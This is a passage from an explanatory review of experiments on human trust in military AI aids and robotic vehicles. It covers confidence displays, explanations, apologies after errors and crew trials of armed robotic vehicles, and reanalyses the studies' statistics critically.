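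People can act on an aid's reported confidence and still gain nothing. Suppose the aid is right on 12 of the 20 missions for which it reports lower confidence. If people become 10 percentage points more likely to reject its advice on all 20, they will, on average, accept right advice 1.2 fewer times and reject wrong advice 0.8 more times. Rejecting more advice, whether right or wrong, helps only if the aid is wrong more than half the time, or if accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice.

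Unlike this kind of overall rating, IMPACT's display can show which part of a plan is uncertain. An operator who sees that the drone's picture quality is uncertain knows to look for a weather report, while one who sees only that the assistant is "somewhat" confident has to check everything or guess. No experiment in either programme compared these two ways of showing uncertainty while keeping the assistant's errors the same.

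## A reconnaissance robot that explains its advice

Ning Wang and David Pynadath of the University of Southern California, working with Susan Hill of ARL, came close to comparing those two ways of showing uncertainty. Their simulated robot scouts a building and advises its human partner whether to put on protective gear before going in. One version adds an overall confidence level to its advice, and another lists its sensor readings. Both make the same mistakes. Chen (2021), in *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, lists this work among research based on the SAT model.

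### From a calculation to a sentence

The robot has a camera that can detect gunmen, a microphone that can pick up suspicious conversations and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It chooses its advice with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard method for making decisions when some facts are hidden. The robot can't observe danger directly, so it combines its sensor readings into a probability that the building is dangerous, which researchers call its belief. It then works out the average result of each possible recommendation, counting both injury and lost time, and gives the better one.

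Suppose that a fifth of the buildings in a town contain gunmen. The robot's model assumes that the camera misses gunmen 20 percent of the time and never reports any who aren't there. It also assumes that the microphone picks up suspicious talk in 80 percent of buildings with gunmen and 20 percent of those without. At one office, the camera detects nobody but the microphone picks up suspicious talk. By Bayes' rule,

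P(gunmen | readings) = (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) / [(0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 1 × 0.2)] = 17%.

These probabilities are invented, but the time penalties come from one of the experiments, where putting the gear on and taking it off took 40 seconds and an injury added three minutes. Going in without gear would lose about 30 seconds on average (17 percent of 180), which is less than 40, so the robot declares the office safe. If its designer had set the injury penalty at ten minutes, the average loss would be about 100 seconds and the robot would recommend gear.

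*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes sentence templates that the software fills in from different parts of the calculation. For this office, the templates would produce messages like these.

| Part of the calculation | Message |
|---|---|
| Chosen recommendation | "I think the office is safe." |
| Belief | "I am 83% confident about this assessment." |
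| Likely outcome | "You have a 17% chance of injury without protective gear." |
| Sensor readings | "My camera has not detected any gunmen. My microphone picked up a suspicious conversation." |
| Assumed sensor accuracy | "My camera will miss gunmen 20% of the time." |
| Costs | "Protective gear will slow you down a little." |

Suppose the camera is broken and never detects gunmen, but the model still assumes it misses only 20 percent of them. The real chance of gunmen in the office is 50 percent, so the partner should wear gear. The messages still describe the robot's calculation accurately, but the calculation rests on a false assumption about the camera.

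The confidence level gives some warning, because it would have been 99 percent if the microphone had picked up a friendly conversation. After a few bad experiences, the partner might learn to wear gear whenever confidence falls below 90 percent. A partner who sees the readings can learn which sensor is at fault. If he has found gunmen in buildings where the camera detected none, he can go by the microphone instead and report the problem. Once the camera is repaired, he can trust it again, whereas a partner following the 90 percent rule would still put on gear unnecessarily. Dzindolet and colleagues' general explanation of why a detector might err included neither a confidence level nor sensor readings.

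### Comparing the messages

For *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and analysed data from 140. Only one was serving in the military. Each person worked with one version of the robot on three missions of eight buildings. Entering a dangerous building without gear was fatal, and the team then had to search the whole town again.

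Half of the robot's versions were always right. The others had a broken camera and were wrong about 17 percent of the time, always by calling a dangerous building safe. After each mission, participants rated their trust in the robot's ability from 1 to 7. The table also includes a message, reported in the companion paper on POMDP explanations, that gave only two sensor readings. The other figures in the two papers largely match, so the papers appear to describe the same participants and don't count as independent evidence.

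| Robot | Message added to the advice | People | Trust | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | None | 31 | 4.3 | 74% | 72% | 52% |
| Faulty | Weapon sensor and camera | about 30 | 4.3 | 77% | 74% | 43% |
| Faulty | All three sensors | 18 | 6.1 | 82% | 87% | 94% |
| Faulty | Confidence level | 19 | 6.2 | 85% | 92% | 97% |
| Always right | None | 30 | 6.4 | 93% | 93% | 77% |
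| Always right | All three sensors | 21 | 6.6 | 93% | 93% | 92% |
| Always right | Confidence level | 23 | 6.2 | 88% | 88% | 95% |

The researchers call the share of advice people followed "compliance", though it also covers reliance on "safe" messages. For the faulty robot, this share didn't differ significantly between messages, but the share of correct decisions did. Combining the two shares with the robot's error rate gives a rough estimate of how often people followed right and wrong advice. Those given no explanation followed about 78 percent of the right advice and 57 percent of the wrong advice. Those shown all three sensor readings followed about 91 and 34 percent, and those shown the confidence level about 96 and 28 percent. Each message therefore reduced both disuse and overtrust. Following every recommendation would have made about 83 percent of decisions correct, more than people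 managed without an explanation.

The two-sensor message brought almost no improvement because it left out the microphone. If the camera detected nobody, people had no other reading that could reveal gunmen. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations raise trust only when they help people decide what to do.

Confidence levels worked better here than in Tatasciore and colleagues' Australian experiment, where they didn't improve accuracy overall. A likely reason is that the faulty robot's confidence dropped when the microphone contradicted the camera, and its advice was often wrong in those cases.

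Trust ratings differed less between the robots when people had explanations. People rated the perfect robot two points above the faulty one when neither gave an explanation, but rated them almost equally when the explanations included confidence levels. Wang and colleagues suggest that the faulty robot earned this trust because its explanations made it more useful. That is reasonable if people were rating the robot and its explanations together, but the ratings would be little help in choosing which robot to send for repair.

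The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers first tested the robot with no explanation and with the two-sensor message, then added the other two messages in a second round, so differences between the rounds could have affected the results. Also, only people given explanations had incomplete data. The second round assigned 100 people to the two new messages, but the analysis includes 81. If people who were doing badly were more likely to give up, the remaining scores make the explanations look better than they were.

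### Students at a military college

*Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with Ericka Rovira of the US Military Academy at West Point, avoided both weaknesses by having every participant use every version of the robot. The participants were 61 students at a US military college, with an average age of 19. The paper doesn't name the college, but Rovira's affiliation suggests that they were West Point cadets. Only three had training in reconnaissance or search and rescue.

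Each student completed eight missions. In each mission, a robot assessed 15 buildings and got 12 right. The robots differed in whether they stated their confidence, whether they looked like a dog or a wheeled machine, and whether they acknowledged errors and promised to learn from them.

| | No explanation | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
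| Advice followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Identified the faulty parts | 41% | 28% |

The same calculation as before suggests that, without an explanation, students followed almost all of the wrong advice and 87 percent of the right advice. When given the confidence level, they followed about 35 percent of the wrong advice and about 90 percent of the right advice. The confidence level helped them reject wrong advice without making them reject more of the right advice.

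Students who got no explanation probably followed the robot's advice because they had no good alternative. Wang and colleagues say these students trusted the robot too much, but the students rated their trust at only 3 out of 7. A mission failed if it took more than ten minutes, and wearing gear in all 15 buildings would have used all of that time. Three injuries would have used nine minutes. Students needed to know which "safe" messages to doubt, and they couldn't tell from the plain message.

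Students who saw the robot's confidence level felt that they understood the robot better, but they were worse at naming the parts that needed repair. Wang and colleagues suggest that students without an explanation had to work out what was wrong, while the others could rely on the percentage. The experiment didn't include a version with sensor readings, so it can't show whether those would have helped students find the fault.

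After the first mission, students trusted the dog-like robot less than the machine-like one (3.58 against 4.39). The researchers had expected them to trust it more, as they might trust a real dog. From the second mission on, the robot's appearance made no significant difference to trust.

Acknowledging errors had no significant overall effect on trust or decisions. Trust rose slightly, from 2.86 to 3.13, when the robot gave no other explanation, but the interaction between acknowledgment and explanation fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). This was a weak test of a promise to learn, because the robot promised to update itself after the mission and the students never worked with it again. In *When Robots Say No* (Hunt, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game in which a robot teammate declined to help them immediately. Explaining the refusal did not prevent the initial drop in trust,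 but trust recovered better over time when the robot explained.

### What trust ratings respond to

*The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2017) reports on 105 online participants who worked with the faulty robot. Trust was highest among people who ignored a wrong recommendation and then followed the next correct one. By the third mission, trust correlated more strongly with making correct decisions (0.54) than with following the robot's advice (0.28). Wang and colleagues think trust may depend on understanding when the robot is right.

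However, people who do well may simply think better of the robot. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, reanalysed data from the building searches, where each version of the robot gave everyone the same sequence of advice. People who made more correct decisions rated the robot as more benevolent and as having more integrity, even after controlling for the explanation they received and how often they followed the advice. People who made 20 percentage points more correct decisions rated the robot's benevolence about 0.6 points higher on the seven-point scale. The results for ability were inconclusive, partly because only 78 people had complete answers.

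Gurney and colleagues also describe a later experiment in which the robot learned from its mistakes over 45 locations. People made more correct decisions when it explained both its advice and what it had learned than when it explained only its advice or nothing. They also followed its advice more often, mainly when it advised going in without gear. A promise to learn may therefore be more useful when the human partner can see what has changed and has time to act on it.

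The USC software's explanations come directly from its calculations. Large language models generate text more freely, so their explanations can read well without matching how the software reached its advice. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model's explanations helped people judge plans more accurately but had little effect on trust, which depended mainly on whether the plans were correct. The planning problem was not military, and there seems to be no published test of such explanations in a military task like the building search.

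### Learning the partner's priorities

A robot and a soldier may estimate the same chance of danger but differ on whether protection is worth the delay. A University of Michigan team studied software that infers its human partner's priorities. In the team's simulated missions, a soldier searches 40 sites, and the software recommends whether to use an armoured robot, which takes about 15 seconds to deploy but prevents injury.

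The software infers priorities from the partner's choices. Suppose it considers the partner equally likely to be cautious, with a weight of 0.8 on health and 0.2 on time, or hurried, with the opposite weights. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) sets the loss from an injury or a delay at 10 points each before weighting. At a site with a 40 percent chance of a threat, a cautious partner expects to lose 3.2 points without the armoured robot and 2 with it. A hurried partner expects to lose 0.8 points without it and 8 with it.

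The software recommends going in without it. In the team's model, the more the partner trusts the software, the more likely he is to accept its advice whatever his own preference. If trust is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the partner refuses, the chance that he is cautious rises from 50 to more than 99 percent. If he accepts, it falls only to 38 percent, because he may have accepted out of trust.

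In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and Shi (2023) tested three strategies with 54 students. The first assumed that the student shared the software's priorities. The second learned the student's priorities, but used them only to predict trust and behaviour. The third also based its advice on those priorities. For 30 students, the software started with a good estimate of typical priorities, taken from earlier participants. For the other 24, it started without one.

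| Starting estimate | Strategy | Average trust (0–1) | Advice accepted, out of 40 | Team performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Does not learn | 0.73 | 36.0 | 61 |
| Good | Learns but does not adapt advice | 0.71 | 35.3 | 60 |
| Good | Learns and adapts advice | 0.72 | 36.0 | 56 |
| None | Does not learn | 0.42 | 28.2 | 46 |
| None | Learns but does not adapt advice | 0.45 | 28.7 | 49 |
| None | Learns and adapts advice | 0.65 | 35.6 | 52 |

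Adapting the advice raised trust and acceptance only when the software lacked a good starting estimate. When it had one, students were less willing to rely on the adaptive version than on the one that didn't learn, perhaps because the adaptive version's advice was less predictable. Performance did not differ significantly between strategies in either experiment, even though the score weighted health and time by each student's stated priorities.

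The adaptive software was recommending more of what students already wanted, so the rise in acceptance doesn't show that they had become better at judging advice. It would recommend protection less often to a soldier in a hurry, which could be a mistake if his commander cared more about avoiding casualties.

In Bhat and colleagues' simulations, a mismatch between the robot's priorities and the simulated human's reduced trust mainly when threats were common. Trust could also be low when both were extremely cautious. The simulated human judged each recommendation by what happened at that site, so advice to use protection looked like a mistake whenever the site had no threat. A soldier who judged advice this way could lose trust in a robot whose information justified its caution.

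## Dutch soldiers and civilians after a drone's mistake

Unneeded advice to take precautions delays a soldier by a few seconds, but a robot that misses a real threat may lose the soldier's trust for the rest of the mission, even if it is usually right. Researchers call an event that lowers trust a trust violation, and the machine's later attempts to restore it trust repair. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, tested whether people lose less trust in a drone if it states how certain it is before a mistake, and whether they regain more if it apologises afterwards. Unusually, they ran the same experiment on 64 civilians and 65 Dutch military personnel.

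### A house search on video

Participants watched about five minutes of video online. They saw a virtual environment from the viewpoint of someone searching two abandoned three-floor houses. A small, insect-like drone flew ahead and gave spoken advice at the start of each floor.

| Floor | Drone's advice | What the searcher then met |
|---|---|---|
| First | Danger, 80% certain: proceed carefully | A laser booby trap, or a safety ribbon left by a colleague |
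| Second | Clear, 70% certain: move forward | A thief, who ran off, or a smoking bomb, which did not explode |
| Third | Clear, 75% certain: move forward | Nothing before the last trust rating |

Every participant saw both houses, with a different drone in each. One drone gave its certainty as a percentage, as in "clearance detected for this environment with 70% certainty". The other gave the same advice without the percentage.

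After the mistake on the second floor, the drone apologised to half of the participants and said nothing to the other half. In the house with the thief, it blamed a "faulty signal from infrared camera" and added, "I am sorry this put you in danger." In the house with the bomb, it blamed another camera and apologised in the same words.

Participants rated their trust on a six-point scale before the mistake, straight after it, and after the advice on the third floor, when they did not yet know whether that advice was right. The eight statements they rated included "The drone provides good advice" and "The drone cares about my wellbeing".

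### How far trust fell and recovered

| | Before the mistake | After the mistake | After the third advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 |
| Soldiers | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 |

The drone's trust score fell by about a third in both groups after one mistake. Civilians then regained about a third of the lost trust, and soldiers about half. Trust rose significantly even among civilians who heard no apology. Kox and colleagues suggest that a short time without new danger was enough to reassure them.

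Stating certainty raised average trust in both groups, from 3.36 to 3.62 among civilians and from 3.35 to 3.54 among soldiers. For civilians, almost all of the benefit came after the mistake. They had trusted the two drones about equally before it, but their trust then fell by about 1.5 points for the drone that gave percentages and 1.9 for the one that did not. That is reasonable, because a drone that reports 70 percent certainty can be expected to be wrong about 3 times in 10.

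The percentage also gave participants a reason to doubt the advice. If 70 percent was accurate, the second floor had a 30 percent chance of danger, yet the drone advised moving forward. If searching a floor carefully takes an extra 30 seconds, caution is worthwhile when walking into danger would lose more than 100 seconds on average. In Wang and colleagues' building searches, an injury lost 180 seconds. A soldier who understood the percentage might therefore trust the drone and still reject its advice. Participants in the house search could not reject it, because the searcher in the video kept walking regardless of what they thought.

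Among civilians, trust rose by 0.80 points after an apology and by 0.34 without one. Kox and colleagues also report that civilians' trust, averaged over all three ratings, was 0.45 points higher in the apology group. That difference overstates the effect of the apology, because the published differences imply that the group was already about 0.3 points ahead at the first rating, before the drone had made any mistake.

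### Whether the two groups differ

Kox and colleagues analysed soldiers and civilians separately and concluded that two of the effects found among civilians did not apply to soldiers. The percentages below show how much of the variation in trust each effect accounts for, leaving out variation due to other causes. The soldiers' percentages were calculated from the published F statistics.

| Effect | Civilians | Soldiers |
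|---|---|---|
| Stating certainty changed how trust developed over time | p = 0.040 (5.1%) | p = 0.092 (4.0%) |
| The apology changed how much trust recovered | p = 0.027 (7.7%) | p = 0.174 (3.1%) |

The effect of stated certainty is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold for civilians but not for soldiers, yet it is nearly the same size in both groups. The results are therefore poor evidence that stated certainty reduces the loss of trust only among civilians.

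The apology results differ more, but chance could easily produce such a pattern. If an apology helped soldiers exactly as much as it seemed to help these civilians, an experiment of this size would still miss the effect about four times in ten. If researchers ran it once on each group, they would find a significant effect in only one group nearly half the time.

A proper test compares the two effects directly. The researchers would put both groups into one analysis and test whether this quantity differs from zero:

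(gain with apology − gain without), civilians − (gain with apology − gain without), soldiers.

The apology increased civilians' recovery by 0.80 − 0.34 = 0.46. If soldiers' scores vary about as much as civilians' do, the apology's effects on the two groups would have to differ by more than about 0.56 for the difference to be significant. So even if the apology had made no difference to the soldiers, the experiment would not have shown that the groups differ. The soldiers' F statistic implies that the apology changed their recovery by roughly 0.3 points, but it doesn't show whether recovery rose or fell. The groups would differ significantly only if the apology had lowered the soldiers' recovery by that much.

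Even a significant difference between the soldiers and civilians would not show that military service caused it. All the soldiers were men, aged 20 to 49, while about half of the civilians were women and none was over 30. Among the soldiers, those more inclined to trust automation in general trusted the drone more at the start. Comparing the soldiers with male civilians of the same ages would be fairer.

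The data do not show that the groups are alike, either. The best-supported result, which appeared in both groups, is that people trust a drone somewhat more if it states how certain it is.

### Saying sorry

Kox and colleagues suggest that the apology failed with soldiers because soldiers seldom apologise in those words. In a debriefing, a few military participants said that it is normal to admit "I was wrong" or "I misjudged the situation", but uncommon to say "I am sorry". The researchers also suggest that an apology may draw attention to the mistake. Kox again offers military custom as a possible reason in her doctoral thesis, *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (2025).

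The explanation is plausible, but it came from a few conversations afterwards, and the experiment did not establish the difference it is meant to explain. The apology also combined regret with a technical explanation, so soldiers may have objected to either. A soldier who hears that the infrared camera is faulty has good reason to doubt the drone's next "clear", since nobody has repaired the camera.

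In an earlier experiment, Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021, *Trust repair in human-agent teams*) had 66 people, most of them students, play a game in which they walked back to base while low on ammunition. A robot companion failed to warn them of an enemy, then admitted that its advice had been wrong. Depending on the group, it also explained the error (the enemy was carrying an ally's weapon), expressed regret, did both or did neither.

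Trust rose significantly only in the group that heard both (p < 0.001), although regret alone came close (p = 0.056). Kox and colleagues conclude that regret was crucial. But the group that heard both had lost the most trust before the apology, even though all four groups had gone through the same events up to then. Unusually low scores tend to move back towards the average at the next rating, so some of this group's recovery would probably have happened anyway. The group still finished with less trust than the one that heard neither.

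Regret and explanation also had no effect on how willing people were to follow the robot's next piece of advice. Average willingness fell from 6.09 to 4.43 after the mistake. The paper describes a six-point scale, but it must have had at least seven points to produce an average of 6.09. An apology may therefore improve what people say about a robot without changing whether they depend on it.

Other research suggests that an apology improves a robot's likeability more than people's confidence in its ability. In *Trust in Human Robot Interaction*, 326 people judged a guide robot that had made an error. They thought it more capable when it identified its mistake and said it would fix it, but they liked it more, and were more inclined to use it, when it simply apologised. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that an apology only partly repaired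 trust, and that it repaired trust in the robot's communication more than trust in its competence.

A drone for soldiers could say "I was wrong. I am switching to the other camera." This would suit the custom the Dutch participants described and give soldiers a reason to expect better advice. To find out whether the wording or the camera switch matters, researchers would need to test "I was wrong" and "I am sorry" with and without the switch.

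### A mistake or a choice

The house search study combined ratings of the drone's advice and its concern for the participant into one score. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), which had a co-author from ARL, measured such judgments separately. Forty-four students walked through a virtual forest and a virtual village behind a partner that was supposed to guide them around explosives. Half followed a human soldier, and the rest followed a four-legged robot. On each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead.

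On one mission, the partner explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Students rated its ability, benevolence (concern for their interests) and integrity from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
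| Weak sensor | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Weak sensor | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Quickest route | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Quickest route | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Quickest route | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Ratings of ability, integrity and benevolence all rose after the explanation about the sensor. After the explanation about the route, ability rose, integrity hardly changed and benevolence fell further. The pattern was much the same for the human and the robot, but both were figures on a screen, and with 22 students per partner the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between them.

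Perceived ability recovered about equally whether the partner admitted to a weak sensor or said it had made a deliberate choice. Some students blamed the sensor and not the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. That could lead to overtrust, because a robot with a weak sensor will miss explosives whatever people think of its software. Every mission included an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from walking on without another explosion.

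Students may have been right to see the partner as less benevolent, since they had learned that it would put speed before their safety. If it had hidden this, they would have trusted it more than it deserved. Yet they were not significantly less willing to take the partner on another mission after it chose speed over safety than after it made an error.

In all these experiments, people rated their trust but had little chance to act on it. Kox acknowledges that participants could not disobey the machine and that their behaviour had no consequences. She and her colleagues have since used a virtual-reality maze in which people can take a different path from the one a drone suggests.

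### Enough trust for the task

A robot can also lose trust by refusing a request, even when it has good reasons. In the firefighting game described earlier, the robot was helping someone leave the building when the player called it. Webb, Hunt and colleagues compared 19 players who read only "I'm busy" with 19 who learned why the robot could not come. Before the refusal, trust was about 8 on a scale from 1 to 10 in both groups. By the end, trust had returned to 7.9 among players who knew the reason, but only to 6.2 among the others (p = 0.026).

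That comparison between groups is good evidence that the explanation helped, at least in a game where the robot came back to help after 30 seconds. The longer questionnaire, Schaefer's trust scale, gives much less support. Scores fell by 6.4 points without the reason, a statistically significant drop, and by 5.8 points with it, which was not significant. The two falls are almost equal, though Webb, Hunt and colleagues treat the difference in significance as a sign that the explanation helped to maintain trust. As with the Dutch soldiers and civilians, the evidence has to come from comparing the groups directly.

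In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) propose keeping trust at a level sufficient for the task, which they call "satisficing", so full recovery may not be the right aim. A robot might raise trust by explaining itself, or lower trust when its abilities no longer suit the task. The team could also give a person more control so that the task requires less trust.

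The proposal draws on an experiment with real robots, reported in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024). Twenty members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter each searched a large room for imaginary gas leaks with two small rovers, which experimenters secretly steered. For half of the participants, the rovers stopped answering calls for three minutes. Even though contact returned, those participants trusted the rovers less at the end than the other participants did. A team in that position could give the person a way to inspect the remaining pipes without the rovers.

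Webb and Hunt suggest estimating trust during a mission from signs such as a person's gaze or how closely their movements match the robot's. Their framework still needs testing as a whole, and a team using it would need to know how reliable the robot is at that moment. In the Dutch house search, the drone had identified a faulty infrared camera. Until someone fixed it, the searcher could have checked each room himself and used the drone only for warnings of danger, which would require less trust than acting on its report that a room was clear.

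## Crews of soldiers and cadets with robotic vehicles

Nearly everyone in the experiments so far worked alone with a machine. An armed robotic vehicle needs several people, and each sees a different part of what it does. The person steering it may distrust its driving while the gunner trusts its aim, and either may adopt the other's opinion. ARL studied such crews in the Wingman programme, in which people in one vehicle direct an armed, unmanned one.

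### Five people and an armed robot

*US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes a crew of five with two Humvees. The whole crew rode in one of them.

| Crew member | Job |
|---|---|
| Driver | Drives the crewed vehicle |
| Commander | Directs the crew and authorises fire on each target |
| Sensor operator | Looks for distant targets with a long-range sensor |
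| Robot operator | Steers the robotic vehicle or gives it points to drive to |
| Robot gunner | Aims the robotic vehicle's weapon and pulls the trigger |

The weapon's software can detect possible targets, follow those the gunner selects and keep the weapon aimed at them. The robot operator can switch between steering by hand and letting the vehicle drive itself. The programme's researchers wanted operators to switch when the mission required it, not because of stress, tiredness or a loss of trust.

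In October 2018, four soldiers and four Marines became the first military crews to operate the system when they took the vehicles onto a range at Fort Benning, Georgia. An engineer drove for both crews. Schaefer, who had earlier written the human-robot trust scale, and her colleagues collected comments and a log of problems but reported no trust ratings.

Crew members said that losing the connection to the robotic vehicle damaged their trust in it, and that they felt unsafe with the weapon because it was unreliable. Of the 32 entries in the log, 24 are technical errors, and only one run had no recorded problem. Distrust of the weapon was justified, since it sometimes jumped when the gunner switched it to fire and once kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch.

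When the connection failed, the display showed only that the connection was down. The developers planned to add a message telling the crew to wait while the system reconnected. ARL had already worked on how a robot should report to soldiers on foot. In *Soldier–Robot Team Communication*, Barber, Abich and colleagues (2018) investigated visual cues that direct a soldier's attention on a display and preferences for how a robot reports. Such preferences are useful to a designer but, as the IMPACT results on uncertainty suggested, they don't show which reports lead to better decisions.

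The Wingman crews reported no information overload and asked for more information. Some robot operators said they had too little to do.

### Fourteen pairs of cadets

ARL then took a simulator version of Wingman to the US Military Academy at West Point. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020) recruited 28 cadets in pairs. One drove the simulated robotic vehicle and the other operated its weapon. The researchers simulated the driver and sensor operator, and a retired Army master gunner played the commander. Each pair went through ten target engagements, five with targets exposed for 100 seconds and five with the standard 50 seconds.

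The aim was to identify which kinds of data might reveal trust and cohesion, meaning how closely crew members hold together. No validated cohesion scale existed for teams of people and machines, so ARL had used its own questionnaire on team readiness in this programme. Neubauer, Lakhmani and colleagues have since developed a cohesion scale for such teams.

Cameras recorded the cadets' faces, and software looked for signs of seven emotions. For most emotions, the signs were somewhat stronger in the second exercise than in the first, and in the gunners than in the drivers. A wristband measured heart rate and the skin's electrical activity. The wristband's software calculated heart rate incorrectly, so the researchers recalculated it from the pulse signal.

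The crews' speech was less useful than the team had hoped. The commander's instructions made up most of the talk, so it was less suited to the common methods of studying how similar people's wording is or who speaks to whom. The team instead used the recordings to time how quickly each crew fired on a target and hit it, which measures performance rather than trust.

Schaefer and colleagues conclude that performance scores and self-ratings don't fully capture trust within a team. That is plausible, but the experiment could not show that facial expressions or heartbeats capture the rest. The researchers varied how long targets were visible, not how well the robotic vehicle worked, so there was no condition in which trust should have been lower. A gunner's frown may have expressed distrust or just concentration on a target about to disappear.

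Milner, Seong and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying New Team Trust and Team Cohesion Metrics*, present the study as an assessment of possible measures. The U.S. Army announced the results more boldly, opening its press release with the claim that crew members and artificial agents "demonstrated trust and cohesion while working together". According to the press release, the commander was Ralph Brewer, one of the ARL researchers. Having the same commander made the 14 crews easier to compare, but the cadets were taking orders from a member of the team studying them. Some of the cohesion in those crews may have been obedience to an experienced gunner.

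### Good shooting and low trust at Fort Carson

The Army tested larger prototypes with soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, in the summer of 2020. Soldiers in two modified Bradley fighting vehicles controlled four robotic vehicles built on the chassis of the M113, an old armoured personnel carrier. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports on a platoon in which eight soldiers trained to drive the robotic vehicles or fire their weapons and four trained to operate the Bradleys.

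Those who ran the robotic vehicles rated their agreement with statements about them from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high).

| The vehicle is… | Robot operators | Robot gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Autonomous | 1.43 | 2.00 |

Every average is below the neutral score of 4. The published averages are consistent with seven sets of ratings from operators and six from gunners. Only eight soldiers had these jobs, so some probably filled in the form more than once. If the operators answered in whole numbers, their averages and spread mean that at least five of the seven answers to each statement were 1, the lowest possible score. One or two very unhappy soldiers could therefore not have produced the operators' low averages unless they answered several times.

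Opinions of the vehicles' awareness systems, such as 360-degree cameras, were more divided. On a scale from 0 to 100, robot operators rated their trust in these systems at 26 on average, while the averages for the other three groups ranged from 43 to 52. The standard deviation was above 30 in every group.

The four crews still shot well, reaching the qualifying score of 70 points out of 100 in 23 of their 28 live-fire engagements, seven per crew. Most of the failures were by the least experienced crew, which was slow to find and destroy its targets. Even after extensive training, the soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology. Their scores therefore partly reflect how well soldiers can operate a robotic vehicle manually, and are little evidence of whether they should have trusted it to do more.

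In discussions after the exercises, soldiers raised doubts about safety and reliability. Brewer and colleagues add that the systems may have explained too little when something went wrong, and that the technology was at an early stage and new to the soldiers. The low ratings may have been accurate at the time, in which case better displays alone would be the wrong remedy.

The gunners' low rating of the vehicle's autonomy is odd, because they had not used its self-driving mode. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators influenced them. They may have, but a gunner whose camera is on the vehicle can also see when it drives badly. To separate these two influences, researchers could have some gunners only watch the vehicle and others only hear the operator.

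If opinions do spread within a crew, its members' ratings are not independent. Twelve soldiers in a few crews may tell researchers little more than a handful of soldiers working alone. One outspoken operator could also lower a whole crew's trust, or raise it too far.

Brewer and colleagues also analyzed transcripts of the crews' speech from four gunnery runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", usually made up 6 to 8 percent of what the crew said, but only about 4 percent in the run with the lowest score. In everyday language they make up about 2.7 percent. The researchers suggest that such words could indicate how well a team is working and perhaps improve on existing measures of trust. With only four runs, the pattern depends heavily on the lowest-scoring run. A crew that fails to find targets also has less reason to say "I see it", so the low share of perception words may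 simply reflect the score.

### What officials reported

Officials described the same experiment more positively. Roque (2020) reported in the defence publication Janes that Brigadier General Ross Coffman called it "100% successful because we learned", which is a claim about the experiment rather than the vehicles. Coffman also said the Army was "blown away" by a map that showed soldiers where the robots were, but that the target-spotting software worked only when the vehicle stood still. While the experiment was still running, AFCEA's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental Muster* reported mostly positive reviews from officials and non-commissioned officers. Those reviews can be sincere and still consistent with the ratings, because an officer may like the idea of a robotic vehicle while a soldier distrusts the prototype he has to drive.

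A larger experiment followed at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2022, with six control vehicles and 12 robotic ones in four platoons. Soldiers carried out reconnaissance and security tasks against other soldiers playing the enemy. *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* (Aliotta, 2022), an article published by the Army, gives officials' impressions but no trust ratings.

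Aliotta quotes Mandel Machart, a specialist who looked after the robots' communications network and had heard soldiers say they were starting to feel comfortable using the robots for reconnaissance in risky areas. His account is second-hand, and he was responsible for part of the system. It is also a weak sign of trust, since soldiers may be happy to send a robot into danger because they don't mind losing it, whether or not they believe what it reports. Major Cory Wallace, who led the Army's work on requirements for the robots, predicted that an unreliable machine "will rarely leave the motor pool". A record of how often units chose to take the robots out would test this prediction better than interviews.

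### Reading trust from the controls

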